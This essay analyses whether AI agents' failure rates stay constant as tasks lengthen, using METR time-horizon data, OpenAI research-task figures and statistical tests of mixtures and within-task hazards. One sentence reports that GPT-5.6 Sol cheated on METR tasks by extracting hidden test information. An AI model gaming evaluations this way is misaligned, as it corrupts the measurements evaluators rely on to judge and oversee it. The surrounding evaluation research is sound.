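The (1 − e)ⁿ argument implies that if an agent's chance of failing is constant per hour of work, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, called its half-life. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this as a model of data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, but called the evidence only suggestive.

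METR gives agents software tasks and measures each task's length by the time a human expert needs. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve for success against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and the 80% horizon is defined likewise. Under a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon is

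log₂(1/0.8) × h ≈ 0.32h

or about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), already found a larger gap, with 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If the failure rate were constant, the 80% horizon would be at least 5.2 hours. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026) reports 3 hours 6 minutes, a figure it takes from the researcher Ethan Mollick. At a constant failure rate, that would correspond to a 50% horizon of about 9.6 hours.

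METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had at the time, and the 50% figure is at that limit. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that analysis choices matter more as models exhaust the task suite. Fixing one modelling mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. A further cut of that size would still leave the prediction for Mythos at 4.1 hours. METR (2026) also found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated, for instance by extracting hidden test information.

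Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR released an update with much longer tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a constant failure rate would put the 80% horizon at about 13 hours.

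The Mythos figures compare short tasks with other, longer tasks, so they don't show how the failure rate changes during a single run. Taken at face value, they suggest that the failure rate per hour falls as tasks get longer, which is the opposite of what accumulating errors would produce. Ord came to think so in 2026, according to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. But a mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates can produce the same pattern. Suppose the agent has a half-life of 1 hour on an eighth of tasks at every length, and 20 hours on the rest. It then succeeds on 80 per cent of 3.1-hour tasks and 50 per cent of 16-hour tasks. Zhao proves that with a logistic curve like METR's, a mixture of constant rates can always explain the data if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Mythos the ratio is at most 19 per cent. Rates that rise within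 each task can also explain the same curve.

OpenAI's internal figures show a similar pattern. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. If the failure rate were constant over time, doubling the task length would square the success rate, giving about 21 per cent for the longer tasks. In March the agents succeeded on 23 per cent of the shorter tasks and 13 per cent of the longer ones, where a constant rate predicts 5 per cent. Differences between tasks are an obvious possible explanation, because the success rate ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing certain kinds of code. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data of this sort to argue that METR's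 time horizons greatly overstate what agents manage in real research. That argument is about which tasks to count, and it does not settle how errors grow with task length.

Zhao used the repeated runs in METR's data to test whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant within each task, two runs of a task both succeed exactly as often as one run succeeds on tasks twice as long. This holds however much tasks differ in difficulty, provided the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. If the rate rises during a task, both runs succeed more often than one run does on tasks twice as long. Zhao's estimates point to a rising rate for all five frontier models in METR's first data release. In the second release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

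This is the only evidence from METR's data that points towards errors growing within a run, and it has another possible explanation. In 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs, the agent either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt, compared with about 60 per cent if the runs were independent. That would happen if some tasks were beyond the agent whatever their length, and this would appear in the test as a rising rate. Shared faults in the set-up of the runs would have the same effect, which is why Zhao compared runs from different batches.

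Testing directly for compounding error requires running the same task at several lengths. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) did this with a repetitive task that had one correct output at each step. A constant, independent error rate didn't fit the results, so the paper models the rate as growing with sequence length, though it notes that the data don't establish its formula. It ran up to 100 trials per length, but errors clustered in batches, which made these equivalent to only about 20 independent trials. Earlier mistakes may also not be what makes the rate rise, since a long context may be harder to process even when every token in it is correct. Replacing the model's own output with a correct transcript partway through, as the arithmetic test did with its digits, would separate the effect of earlier mistakes from the effect of length.
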